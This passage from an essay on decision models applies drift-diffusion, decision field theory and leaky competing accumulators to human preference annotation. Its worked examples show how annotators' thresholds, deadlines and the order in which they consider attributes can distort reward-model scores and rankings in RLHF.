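Choices between pairs can still violate the logit rule. Suppose A and B are similar, so thinking about either attribute affects both in much the same way, while C is very different. Let the average advantage be 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If the standard deviation of the advantage is 1 for the similar pair and 3 for the two dissimilar pairs, A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time. From these two rates, the logit rule predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the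 time. This also violates stochastic transitivity, because A beats C less often than it beats B. Busemeyer and Diederich report that Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini found such violations systematically in 1994.

How strong an option appears can also depend on its opponent. Roe and colleagues simulated a version of another Mellers and Biagini experiment in which options A and B each faced the same opponents. Against an opponent similar to A, A won 99% of the time and B won 63%. Against an opponent similar to B, B won 99% of the time and A won 77%. For reward models, this is a reason to doubt that a win means the same thing against every opponent.

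These patterns count against the logit rule, but they don't favour decision field theory over every random utility model, because Thurstone's full formula, which allows for correlated impressions, can produce them too. When all the choices are made under the same deadline, Thurstone's formula and decision field theory can make identical predictions about pairs. Busemeyer and Diederich acknowledge that decision field theory can't accommodate occasional reports of people who usually choose A over B and B over C but don't usually choose A over C.

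### The drift-diffusion model and the leaky competing accumulator

The drift-diffusion model is a simpler relative of the two-option version of decision field theory. In this model, which Krajbich (2026) compares to a tug-of-war in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, a person keeps a running total of the difference in evidence between two options and chooses when the total reaches one of two thresholds. The drift is the average rate at which the total moves towards one option. Other parameters set the amount of noise, the starting point, the distance between the thresholds, and the time spent on anything besides evaluation, such as pressing a button. If the preference state in decision field theory carries over in full from one step to the next, the process becomes a drift-diffusion model with a constant drift. Under reasonable assumptions, this process is the fastest way to reach a given level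 of accuracy. According to Krajbich, researchers still disagree about whether evidence leaks away over time and whether people lower their thresholds as they deliberate. It is also less clear how to extend the model to more than two options.

The leaky competing accumulator gives each option its own running total. These totals leak over time and suppress one another, as preference states do in decision field theory, but they can never fall below zero. Usher, Elhalal and McClelland (2008), in *The neurodynamics of choice, value-based decisions, and preference reversal*, write the change in option i's total, y(i), over a short time as:

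dy(i) = [−k y(i) − w × (sum of the other totals) + I(i)] dt + noise

Here k is the leak, w is the strength of suppression, and I(i) is the incoming support for option i. Late information counts for more when the leak is stronger than the suppression, and early information counts for more when the suppression is stronger.

The floor at zero is the main point of dispute between the two groups. Marius Usher and James McClelland argue that the totals stand for the firing rates of neurons, which can't be negative. With a floor, a poor option can't boost another option, so decision field theory's explanation of the attraction effect no longer works. Busemeyer and his colleagues replied by suggesting how a brain could implement negative states. Usher and colleagues explain the attraction effect through loss aversion, the tendency to weigh disadvantages more heavily than equal advantages. When D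 joins A and B, B has a large disadvantage against both A and D on the attribute where they are strong. A has a large disadvantage only against B. They explain the compromise effect similarly. Each extreme option has a large disadvantage against the other, while the middle option has only small ones.

Usher and colleagues tested the two explanations of the compromise effect with 143 volunteers. In some trials, after a participant chose one of three options, the program announced that that option was unavailable and asked for a quick second choice. If the extremes rise and fall together, as in decision field theory, a person who has just picked one extreme should often pick the other next. Instead, participants picked the middle option more than 90% of the time. Those who sometimes picked the other extreme took an average of 6.3 seconds to do so, compared with 4.3 for the middle option. This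 seems to support the leaky competing accumulator, but Busemeyer suggested that an unavailable option may act like the inferior option in the attraction effect and boost whichever remaining option it most resembles, which is the middle one. Usher and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

Their other experiments suggest that the compromise effect may depend less on context than it seems. Participants preferred the middle option to an extreme one even when they saw only those two, especially when the extreme option was far from the middle one. People may prefer a balance of attributes, and a fixed utility could represent that preference.

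### Rankings that become pairs

Context effects could still enter preference data when annotators rank several responses together, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did. A pair taken from such a ranking looks the same in the dataset as a separate comparison, but the labeler ordered the two responses while also seeing the others.

Both models describe only the choice of a single option, so whether this matters depends on how people produce a ranking. Suppose labelers deliberate until a deadline and then sort the responses by their preference states. Under decision field theory, the attraction effect would remain after the split. In the simulation where A and B were tied as a pair, adding D put A first 69% of the time. A must then rank above B in at least 69% of rankings. Under the logit rule, that implies a utility gap of at least 0.8 between two responses that would have tied on their own.

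The similarity effect would mostly disappear, because a near-copy of A takes first places from A but has little effect on the order of A and B. The compromise effect would disappear too. In Roe and colleagues' simulation, the middle option wins more first places, but its average preference state is no higher than that of the extremes, so it should rank above each of them only half the time. Under the leaky competing accumulator, however, the middle option has a real advantage over each extreme, which would carry over into the pairs. The second choices in Usher and colleagues' experiment also suggest such an advantage, although the participants chose between everyday options, such as laptops, with only two attributes each.

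AI responses differ in many more ways, so these effects may be weaker in annotation. But one model's responses to the same prompt may well include close variants, some slightly worse than others, and these are the conditions for the attraction effect. Developers could test for it by having some annotators rank the full set and others compare only two of the responses, A and B. If annotators prefer A to B more often when they rank the full set, the other responses have affected the label.

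## When a deliberation model gives back the logit rule

An annotator can deliberate and still choose exactly as the logit rule predicts, if evidence accumulates at a constant average rate and the annotator stops at a fixed threshold. Showing that annotators deliberate therefore does not by itself refute the rule. But deliberation does change what a reward model's scores measure, because the gap between two scores then depends partly on how cautious the annotators were, or on how long they had.

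### From thresholds to the logistic function

In the drift-diffusion model, the annotator's preference state X starts at zero, and positive values favour A. Over a short time h, X changes by a normal random amount with mean v · h and variance h, where v is the drift. The annotator chooses A if X reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first.

Srivastava, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models*, find the probability of each choice with a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. X is not a martingale, because it drifts towards one threshold. But exp(−2vX) is. A short time h multiplies it, on average, by

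exp(−2v · vh) · exp((2v)² · h / 2) = exp(−2v²h) · exp(2v²h) = 1

The first factor comes from the drift and the second from the noise, and they cancel.

At the start X is zero, so exp(−2vX) is 1. A fair game stays fair when the player decides when to stop, provided that they can't see the future, so the expected value is still 1 when the annotator reaches a threshold. At that moment X is either b or −b. If p is the probability of choosing A, then

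p · exp(−2bv) + (1 − p) · exp(2bv) = 1

Solving for p gives (exp(2bv) − 1) / (exp(2bv) − exp(−2bv)), which simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Srivastava and colleagues state the stopping theorem for decisions with an upper time limit, but this annotator could deliberate for any length of time. The result still holds because exp(−2vX) stays between two fixed values until the annotator chooses, so we can impose a time limit and then raise it until almost all deliberations finish within it.

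This is the logit rule with a score gap of 2bv. If v is 0.4 and b is 1, the gap is 0.8 and the annotator chooses A 69% of the time. If b is 2, the gap is 1.6 and the share rises to 83%, although A seems no better than before. Choices become more consistent but take longer. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gives a formula for the average decision time, which here is (b/v) · tanh(bv) and rises from 0.95 to 3.3 units.

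As Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, choices depend on v and b only through their product, so even unlimited choice data can't separate the two. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, call the threshold a "magnification lens" for differences in utility. Their formula has no factor of 2 because they give each option its own noise with unit variance, which doubles the variance of the difference.

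Baldassi and colleagues also show that the logit rule can hold with more than two options. In their algorithm, a person holds one option as the current favourite, compares it with a challenger from the set, keeps the winner and repeats. If each comparison follows the drift-diffusion model, and A is as likely to challenge B as B is to challenge A, then after many comparisons the person's choice follows Luce's rule. Each option's score is its utility times the threshold. This suggests that the context effects in decision field theory come from its assumptions about attention and competition, rather than from deliberation alone.

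### Where the match is only approximate

The logistic form is exact only if the annotator starts neutral. Suppose they lean towards whichever response they read first, so their preference state starts halfway to that response's threshold. With v at 0.4 and b at 1, they choose A 88% of the time when they read it first and 41% of the time when they read it second. If each response comes first equally often, A wins 64% of comparisons, which under the logit rule implies a gap of 0.59 instead of 0.8. Averaging the log odds for the two reading orders gives exactly 0.8, but this requires a record of which response the annotator read first.

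The threshold must also stay constant. *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2019) allows it to change over time. The log odds of a choice made at time t are then 2v times the threshold at t. If people lower their thresholds as they deliberate, quick choices are more reliable than slow ones, and the pooled choices follow a mixture of logistic curves. Drift that varies from one occasion to the next also produces a mixture. These departures from the logit rule would be hard to see in preference data with one label per pair.

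### Choosing at a deadline

Now suppose the annotator chooses at a fixed deadline, t, instead of at a threshold. By then, the preference state has a normal distribution with mean vt and standard deviation √t. The annotator chooses A if the state is above zero, which has probability

P(A over B at time t) = Φ(vt / √t) = Φ(v√t)

Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, so this is the probit rule, with a gap that grows with the square root of the time available. The gap grows because evidence builds up in proportion to time, while the noise partly cancels out and so builds up more slowly.

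With a drift of 0.4, the annotator chooses A 66% of the time at t = 1 and 79% at t = 4. A reward model fitted with the logit rule would give reward gaps of 0.64 and 1.31. Because the logit and probit curves are so similar, it would be very hard to tell from the choices alone whether annotators had stopped at a threshold or a deadline.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) builds deliberation time into the logit rule for any number of options. A person's initial bias determines their choice probabilities when they have no time to deliberate, and they choose the best option when they have unlimited time. Between these extremes, more time makes them more likely to choose the better options.

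### One preference, two strengths

The examples below treat the drift v as the true advantage of one response over another. This assumption favors the model, because Krajbich notes that drift also reflects the person's ability and how easy the options are to tell apart.

Under a deadline, if the preference state never fades, even a tiny advantage leads to near-certain choices after enough time. A leaky state is less extreme. Suppose an annotator keeps 90% of the preference state at each step and adds a valence that averages 0.05 in favour of A, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The formulas from the clarity and accuracy example, with 0.05 as the average valence and 0.09 as its variance, give these results:

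| Steps before choosing | Mean | Standard deviation | Chooses A | Implied logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.404 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.439 | 0.683 | 74% | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.688 | 77% | 1.19 |

The gap for this pair nearly triples between 2 and 20 steps. If half the labels came after 2 steps and half after 20, A would win 67% of comparisons. The fitted gap would be about 0.69, which matches neither the gap at 2 steps nor the gap at 20.

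In the usual form of RLHF, this difference carries through to the trained language model. A developer who gave annotators more time would get a model that favoured A more, and might wrongly conclude that people felt strongly about the pair.

As in the earlier example, extra time doesn't change which response wins more often, so rushing this comparison distorts only the strength of the preference.

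### How uneven care can reverse an order

When annotators use the same threshold for every pair, it multiplies every gap by the same number and the ranking stays correct. The ranking can be wrong when they judge some pairs more carefully than others.

A, B and C are three responses to one prompt. A is better than B by 0.4, and C is better than B by 0.3, so A is better than C by 0.1. Annotators compare A with B in a hurry and C with B more carefully.

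| Comparison | True advantage (v) | Threshold (b) | Better response wins | Fitted gap (2bv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.4 |
| C against B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.6 |

If B's score is 0, the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and C a score of 0.6. It therefore ranks C above A, although every annotator agrees that A is better and none of them changed their mind.

This weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the scores. Here the smaller gap produces the more reliable choices, contrary to their assumption. Their classifier would make the same mistake as the reward model, because C wins more often than A.

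The reversal depends on comparing A and C indirectly, through B. In a direct comparison, a positive drift always gives A more than half the choices, however low the threshold. Adding an equal number of careful comparisons between A and C would correct the ranking in this example, because A would win 55% of them and finish with more total wins than C. But a response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so the reward model relies heavily on what it learned from other pairs.

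The reward model learns about traits in the same indirect way. Suppose annotators hurry through comparisons between answers that differ in accuracy and take more care when the answers differ in tone. If accuracy is worth 0.4 to them and tone 0.3, the reward model could learn a value of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for tone. It would then score a polite but inaccurate answer above an accurate but brusque one, although the annotators would prefer the accurate one. This example assumes that the values of the two traits add up, but similar distortion is likely in any model that generalises from one comparison to another.

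Reversals are less common than the example may suggest, partly because the ratio between the thresholds has to exceed the ratio between the true gaps. In the example, the thresholds differ by a factor of 2 and the gaps by a factor of only 1.33. If A were better than B by 0.9, a reversal would require the careful threshold to be more than three times the hurried one.

For the order to change, care also has to vary with the content. If half the annotators on each pair were hurried and half careful, the fitted gaps would be about 0.59 for A over B and 0.45 for C over B, so A would stay ahead. Assigning pairs to annotators at random therefore preserves the order when some people are more careful than others, but it doesn't help when everyone hurries over the same kind of response.

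### When annotators are likely to be uneven

People adjust their thresholds to their circumstances. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) fitted drift-diffusion models to a task in which the instructions alternated between speed and accuracy. The estimated thresholds were generally higher when the instructions stressed accuracy, and only in those trials did they also rise slightly as the task became harder. So even within one set of instructions, people may take more care over some items than others. The estimated drift was slightly higher under speed instructions, so hurrying people may change more than their threshold.

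Annotators paid a fixed amount per label have a reason to hurry. Bogacz and colleagues prove that a single threshold maximises correct responses per unit of time by balancing accuracy against speed. But annotators earn as much for a careless label as for a careful one, so pay alone gives them no reason to set a threshold above zero. Quality checks can give them a reason, but probably a stronger one for some comparisons than for others, because reviewers can catch a preference for a factually wrong answer more easily than a careless choice between two poems.

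Long responses are another likely cause. If an annotator earns the same for a pair of essays as for a pair of one-line answers, reading the essays carefully takes more time for no extra pay. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who has spent three minutes reading may not mind thinking for a few more seconds. Bogacz and colleagues warn that an experimenter who tries to change a task's difficulty may change people's thresholds instead, and longer responses could change the difficulty, the thresholds, or both.

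Fatigue may lower the threshold, but it could also add noise. If c is the standard deviation of the noise, the score gap becomes 2bv/c². Doubling c with everything else unchanged cuts a gap of 0.8 to 0.2, so the annotator chooses the better response only 55% of the time. The annotator also reaches a threshold sooner, after 0.25 units of time on average instead of 0.95, and so would look hurried even if they required as much evidence as before.

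It is unclear how large these differences are in real preference data. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) describe the threshold as reflecting both the task and the person, but they set it to 1 for everyone in their main analysis. Echenique and colleagues also assume that all annotators share one threshold, though they acknowledge that caution may vary across annotators and over time, and that unobserved variation in the threshold is "not harmless" to their method.

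### What scale parameters can correct

A defender of the logit rule can reply that uneven care calls for a small repair and not a new theory. The repair is to give each annotator a scale parameter, α, which multiplies every score gap in that annotator's choices:

P(annotator j chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ · (s(A) − s(B))))

If annotators follow the drift-diffusion model, α is proportional to their threshold. In the example, giving the hurried annotators an α of 1 and the careful ones an α of 2 turns the fitted gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 back into 0.4 and 0.3, so A ranks first again. The developer has to fix one annotator's α, or the average, just as the ordinary rule fixes the noise scale.

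Estimating α requires a record of who made each choice, and different annotators must judge the same pairs or random samples from the same pool. If hurried annotators compare only A with B, and careful ones only C with B, their choices can't separate the effect of care from that of preference. If both groups instead compare A with B, and the hurried group chooses A 60% of the time and the careful group 69%, the log-odds are about 0.4 and 0.8, so the careful annotators' α must be twice as large.

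A reliable estimate requires many labels from each annotator. If every pair had a true gap of 0.4, each annotator would need to judge about 220 pairs for a twofold difference in care to show up at two standard errors. With a true gap of 1, about 60 would be enough. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked outputs for an average of about 800 prompts each, so a dataset of that kind could support the correction. Echenique and colleagues note that many large datasets are anonymous or contain too few comparisons per annotator, which makes the correction impossible.

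Even with enough data, α can be interpreted in more than one way. An annotator with a large α may be careful or may feel more strongly about every difference between responses, and dividing by α removes both effects. Someone with unusual tastes will often disagree with the shared scores, so the model may assign them a low α and discount their choices as if they had chosen carelessly. A developer could also let each annotator value traits differently, but this would require even more labels.

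Correcting for items is harder. If every pair has its own scale as well as its own utility gap, the developer has to estimate two unknown numbers from a single choice probability, and collecting more labels for that pair doesn't help. The developer must assume that the scale depends on something recorded, such as the length of the responses, the type of task or how long the annotator had been working. Echenique and colleagues suggest a version of this for their method, which uses response times to separate v from b. They would estimate one threshold for each observed group, such as a task type or an annotation interface.

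Grouping works only if the developer can tell a difference in care from a difference in preference. Time of day is fairly easy to test, because annotators can judge the same pairs early and late in a shift. Length is harder to test, because a shorter version of an essay is a different response. The developer could pay annotators by the hour to judge a random sample of long and short pairs without a quota. If the log odds grew by the same factor for long and short pairs, relative to the usual labels, the usual labels would probably have the right balance between long and short pairs. If the log odds grew more for the long pairs, annotators had been hurrying over long responses, and the difference between the two factors would give the size of the correction.

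## When the preference changes direction during deliberation

Uneven care can put responses in the wrong order even when no annotator changes their mind. An annotator may also lean towards A after twenty seconds and B after two minutes, so the label depends on when they stop. Models of deliberation allow such reversals only under certain conditions. Experiments show that time limits and the order of information can change how often people choose an option, but the majority choice often stays the same.

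### The conditions for a reversal

If an annotator starts neutral and their drift favours A throughout, they choose A close to 50% of the time when they stop almost at once, and more often the longer they deliberate. This holds whether they stop at a deadline or a threshold. Busemeyer and Diederich cite a proof of the same result for decision field theory with a threshold. Noise can still produce the wrong label on a given occasion, but extra time never makes B the more likely choice.

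An initial lean can cause a reversal if it opposes the drift. In the earlier example of reading order, reading B first started the annotator halfway to B's threshold of 1, and they chose A only 41% of the time despite a drift of 0.4 towards A. With a threshold of 2 and the same lean of 0.5, they would choose A 73% of the time, because the drift has longer to overcome the lean. Under a deadline, the average preference state changes from favouring B to favouring A at t = 1.25.

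People can pick up such a lean from the task itself. In *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, a study of food choices, participants were quicker to refuse a food than to accept it unless it was both tasty and healthy. They may have prepared in advance to refuse because they saw tasty but unhealthy foods more often than any other kind. An annotator who has seen the longer answer win all morning could similarly lean towards it before reading either answer.

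A preference can also reverse because the drift changes direction. This happens when the annotator considers the attributes one after another and they favour different responses, or when the annotator discovers something late, such as a false claim in the last paragraph. The same equations describe both cases, but in the first the annotator knew the relevant facts and had not yet weighed them, while in the second the annotator had not yet learned them.

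The majority of a group can reverse without any of this. For example, 40% of annotators might have a drift of 1 towards A and 60% a drift of 0.2 towards B, with everyone starting neutral. About 55% of the group would then choose A at a deadline of 0.25, but only 41% would at a deadline of 100. Early on, the annotators with weak preferences choose almost at random, so the minority with strong preferences decides the result. Given enough time, nearly everyone chooses the option they favour, so most choose B. A difference between quick and slow labels therefore doesn't prove that any individual's preference changed direction.

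### Style first, then accuracy

Suppose an annotator thinks about style for the first 10 steps and about accuracy after that. Style favours A by 0.15 a step, and accuracy favours B by 0.10 a step. The annotator's preference state doesn't fade.

On the average path, the state climbs to 1.5 at step 10 and then falls, reaching zero at step 25 and −2 at step 45. An annotator with a threshold of 1 chooses A at about step 7, before thinking about accuracy. An annotator with a threshold of 2 never reaches the threshold for A and chooses B at step 45. The two annotators differ only in how cautious they are, since they have the same values and consider the attributes in the same order.

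Noise makes the result less clear-cut. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, choices at a fixed deadline look like this:

| Deadline (steps) | Average preference state | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 87% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 94% |
| 25 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 45 | −2.00 | 16% |

A logit rule fitted to the labels at step 10 would give A a lead of about 2.8, while one fitted to the labels at step 45 would give B a lead of about 1.7. Between steps 5 and 10, more time makes the annotator choose A more consistently, even though they will later prefer B. Quick labels can therefore be highly consistent and still disagree with slower ones.

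Under the threshold rule, noise matters even more. If deliberation is continuous, with the same average path and amount of noise, an annotator with a threshold of 1 chooses A about 86% of the time. With a threshold of 2, they choose A about 50% of the time, although the average path leads to B. The average path peaks at 1.5, but in nearly 40% of cases noise carries the state up to 2 before the annotator turns to accuracy. B clearly wins only with a higher threshold, such as 3, where A's share falls to about 16%.

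Forgetting makes the reversal happen earlier. If the annotator keeps only 90% of their preference state at each step, the early evidence about style fades, and the average state falls below zero by step 17 instead of after step 25.

An annotator is unlikely to change topic at exactly step 10 and never look back. Diederich's multi-attribute version of decision field theory makes the switch random. At each step, the person stays with the current attribute or moves to the other with fixed probabilities. If they stay with style with probability 0.9, they spend 10 steps on it on average before switching. If they stay with accuracy with probability 0.95, they spend 20 steps on it before returning. In the long run they therefore spend a third of their time on style, and the average drift is

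0.15 × 1/3 − 0.10 × 2/3 = −0.017

per step, slightly in favour of B. Starting with style still gives A an early lead, which now lasts until about step 67 on average because the annotator keeps returning to style. If they left each attribute with probability 0.1, they would spend half their time on each. The long-run drift would then be 0.025 in favour of A, and the average preference would never reverse. In this example the annotator must spend less than 40% of their time on style for accuracy to win in the end.

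The attribute the annotator considers first also matters little if they switch between attributes many times before choosing, because the evidence becomes a blend with nearly constant drift. The order effect can be strong only if the annotator stays with one attribute long enough to reach a decision, or nearly reach one, before considering the other.

Busemeyer and Diederich report that preferences tend to reverse under time pressure when the most important attribute slightly favours one option and a less important attribute strongly favours the other. They cite experiments by Svenson and Edland (1987) and work by Diederich (1997). They assume that people consider the most important attribute first. In their calculation, people choose the option it favours more than half the time under a short time limit and less than half the time under a longer one.

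### Time limits and the order of information

Choices between less money sooner and more money later provide some of the clearest evidence on timing. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked 126 university students to choose between rewards such as 40 units in 7 days and 60 units in 30 days. The students made 300 such choices, and the experimenters paid out one at random. Depending on the block, the students had to answer within 2 seconds, could take as long as they liked, or had to wait 10 seconds before answering.

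Participants chose the larger, later reward 65.5% of the time under the 2-second limit, 58.9% without a limit and 53.9% after the enforced wait. Most choices favored that reward in all three conditions, so the overall preference changed in strength but not direction. But a neutral start and constant drift would produce the opposite pattern, with quick choices closer to 50% than slow ones.

The averages also combine two groups that responded differently to time pressure. Chen and colleagues tracked each student's mouse to estimate when the size of the rewards and the length of the delays began to influence its path. Size seemed to come first for 99 students, who chose the later reward more often under time pressure. Delay seemed to come first for 26, who chose the later reward less often. The time limit strengthened people's existing patience or impatience, as the theory predicts if each person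 relies more on whatever they consider first.

Under this measure of timing, an attribute counted as having entered the decision once its effect on the mouse's path became statistically significant and stayed that way. But an attribute with a large effect will pass this test sooner than one with a small effect, even if the person began considering both at the same moment. Part of the estimated lag could therefore reflect how much each student cared about money and delay. A model fitted to choices and response times gave similar estimates, and simulations suggested that this model can distinguish a lag from a difference in weight. However, correlations between the lag and the choices are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the order directly.

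Chen and colleagues ran four such experiments, with 43 to 69 students in each. They displayed the amounts of money before the delays in some blocks and the delays first in others. In two of the experiments, students could answer before the second attribute appeared. Students in one of these did so on 45.3% of the money-first trials, so part of the effect came from choosing after seeing only one attribute. The other two experiments prevented this by making students wait 1.5 seconds, until both attributes were visible.

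| Share choosing the later reward | Money first | Both together | Delay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answers allowed, first experiment | 63.0% | 57.8% | 52.7% |
| Early answers allowed, repeat | 66.6% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| No early answers, first experiment | 57.0% | 52.8% | 48.1% |
| No early answers, repeat | 63.9% | 59.2% | 54.8% |

The shift was about 9 percentage points when students could not answer early. The average crossed 50% in only one experiment. Each average covers many different pairs of rewards, though, and a shift of this size would reverse a pair that was already close to even, but not one in which one option was far ahead. An earlier study by Fisher found no significant effect of display order. Chen and colleagues suggest that Fisher's other manipulation, which varied how long people saw each attribute, may have overwhelmed the effect of order.

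In gambling studies, preferences also change with the time people have to choose. In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, 36 people chose between gambles with the same expected value but different levels of risk. They chose less risky gambles when they had 8 seconds than when they had 16 or 32. *Risk and Reward Preferences under Time Pressure* (2014) used limits of 1, 3 and 5 seconds and found that aversion to variable outcomes declined as people had more time, while sensitivity to the expected reward stayed the same. If time changes the weight of one attribute and not another, it can reverse the preference in some pairs but not others. This is harder to correct than a change in overall consistency, because a single scale parameter can't change the relative importance of two attributes.

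### Do people consider taste before health?

If people think about taste before health, a hurried choice should favour the cake over the apple. *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)*, a review of mouse-tracking research, reports that Sullivan and colleagues found taste began to influence movements about 195 milliseconds before health did. Lim and colleagues replicated the effect and found that it shrank when calorie information appeared beside the food. In *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, taste began to matter after 899 milliseconds on average and health after 1,044, in choices that took 1.63 seconds. These estimates also depend on when an effect becomes statistically significant, so taste may appear to act earlier partly because it matters more.

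In *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices*, Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction by controlling how long people had to choose. In a laboratory experiment with 161 participants, the time available ranged from 0.4 to 2 seconds. An online experiment with 318 participants compared a limit of 1 second with a window between 2 and 3 seconds. The analysis included only choices between a food that the participant rated as healthier and one that they rated as tastier.

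The result was the opposite of what the taste-first account predicts. In the online experiment, participants chose the healthier food 22% of the time when rushed and 17% when they had more time. The laboratory experiment found the same pattern. Köster and colleagues say this could mean that health was more likely to influence the decision when time was short. But constant drift towards tasty food would also explain it, because choices would start near 50% and become more consistent with time. Participants chose the tasty food far more often at both speeds, so their preference did not reverse.

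Köster and colleagues also tried to change which attribute participants considered first by having them rate foods for health, taste or both before choosing. In the online experiment, those who rated health alone chose the healthier food 27% of the time, compared with 16% of those who rated both. If the ratings had made participants consider health earlier, the effect should have been larger in rushed choices, but neither experiment found a significant difference. The ratings seem to have made health matter more throughout the choice rather than earlier in it. Köster and colleagues describe previous evidence as mixed. One reanalysis found that health instructions had a stronger effect on quick choices, while an experiment found that taste came first even after participants read about the importance of health.

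We therefore can't assume an order effect in annotation just because one attribute is more vivid than another. Asking annotators to rate accuracy before choosing might increase the weight they give it without changing when they consider it. The added weight would be enough to change the labels, but the change might be just as large for slow annotators as for hurried ones.

### Order, bias or a change of strategy

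When time pressure changes a preference, several mechanisms could be responsible. Starting bias and attribute order are particularly hard to tell apart because both affect quick choices more than slow ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model with separate starting times for the attributes did not predict new choices significantly better than a standard drift-diffusion model with a starting bias. One way to tell them apart is that a bias that exists before the options appear has the same size for every pair, whereas the effect of considering style first should be larger when the responses differ more in style.

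Alternatively, people under time pressure may change strategy instead of stopping the same process early. They might compare the options only on the attribute that matters most to them. Köster and colleagues describe a more general version of this idea, the dual-process account, in which quick choices come from automatic associations and slower ones from weighing the outcomes. On this view, an annotator with ten seconds uses a different method, such as picking the response with the tidier layout, rather than starting a careful comparison and leaving it unfinished.

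Chen and colleagues' results count against a simple dual-process account, which would predict that time pressure pushes everyone in the same direction. Their display experiments also changed choices without a deadline, so an order effect doesn't require time pressure. But the results don't rule out strategy change. If each person switches to whichever attribute matters most to them, patient people would become more patient under pressure and impatient people less patient, as Chen and colleagues found. A display that puts one attribute first might also suggest to people that this attribute is important.

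When a reward model is trained on quick labels, either mechanism affects the scores in much the same way, but the difference matters more for choosing a remedy. If annotators stop partway through a fixed sequence, changing the sequence would help even under a tight time limit. If they have switched to a cruder strategy, they may need more time or a reason to use the time they have.

### From two seconds to two minutes

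These experiments differ greatly from annotation in timescale. Without a time limit, Chen and colleagues' participants took 2.1 seconds on average to compare two amounts and two dates. de Langis and colleagues' annotators took roughly a third of a second per word, so a pair of 200-word responses would take just over two minutes to read in full. A lag of 0.2 seconds between taste and health is weak evidence of how an annotator's view develops over two minutes.

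Reading might produce larger order effects than the laboratory tasks because annotators notice a text's attributes gradually. They see tone and formatting almost at once, but an error in the final paragraph can't affect their choice until they reach it. If the first response is friendly and has an error 150 words in, annotators take about 50 seconds to reach the error, and those who decide sooner have no chance to reverse their preference.

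However, annotators may read both responses before weighing them, which would make the order of the text matter less. They can also reread, and those with a rubric may consider each criterion in turn regardless of layout. Writing a justification could help if it makes annotators look for something they would otherwise miss, but they could also write one for a choice they have already made. The laboratory studies support the claim that order can change preferences, but they don't provide an effect size that can be applied to a preference dataset.

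A direct test would randomly assign annotators to a short or long time limit and have both groups judge the same pairs of AI responses. Suppose A wins 65% of quick comparisons and 20% of slow ones. About 15 labels in each condition would usually be enough to detect that difference. Showing that A is ahead in the quick condition would take about 85 labels, because 65% is closer to 50% than to 20%. Detecting a small reversal, from 55% to 45%, would take nearly 400 labels in each condition. These figures are for one pair chosen in advance, and they assume independent labels from different people and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. A search through thousands of pairs would turn up some apparent reversals by chance, so a second set of labels would be needed to confirm them.

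The experiment would also need to separate deliberation from reading. Everyone could finish reading both responses, then half could choose immediately while the other half waited and reconsidered. If the groups differed only when the quick group had no time to finish reading, late information would be the likely cause. If they still differed after everyone had finished, something must have changed while they were weighing what they had read. To find out whether individuals had reversed their preference, the experimenters could record a first choice and then a revised one, though asking for the first choice might make people reluctant to change it.

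### When quick and slow labels go into the same dataset

Most preference datasets combine labels without regard to how long each one took. Suppose that 70% of the labels for a pair are quick and favour A 65% of the time, while 30% are slow and favour A only 20% of the time. A's overall share is

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.515

A therefore wins 51.5% of the comparisons. With enough such labels, the logit rule gives A a lead of about 0.06, which looks like near-indifference. But quick labels alone would give A a lead of 0.62, and slow labels alone would give B a lead of 1.39. The stored labels would not distinguish this pair from one that annotators found hard to separate at any speed.

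A wins only if more than two-thirds of the labels are quick. If the share of quick labels fell from 70% to 65%, A's share would drop to 49.25% and B would win, even though no annotator's judgment under either time limit had changed. A vendor could cause such a shift by changing a quota or a rate of pay. Collecting more labels with the same mix would make the developer more certain of the pooled figure, but the result would still depend on the mix.

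*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when labels depend on hidden context, which is information missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include who the annotator was, which instructions they followed and the day of the week. Deliberation time is also hidden context if it affects the choice and the reward model receives only the text.

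A reward model trained with the logit rule provably ranks responses by their Borda count in the idealised case where data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the model can give each response any score. In elections, the Borda count gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. Here it is the average probability that a response wins against the other responses in the set.

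The reason follows from the loss function. Training stops changing response A's score when the number of wins the model predicts for A matches the number A actually has, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the scores finite. With r for the score and σ for the logistic function, and leaving out the adjustment, the condition is:

sum over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = sum over B of P(A over B)

The left side rises with r(A), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This holds whether the wins came from quick labels, slow labels or a mixture.

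With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority, so A ranks first in the example above. Adding comparisons with a third response, C, can reverse that ranking. If A beats C in 60% of the pooled labels and B beats C in 70%, A's average win rate against the other two responses is 55.75% and B's is 59.25%. The reward model then ranks B above A, although A won their direct comparison. As with uneven care, the score depends on which other comparisons are in the dataset.

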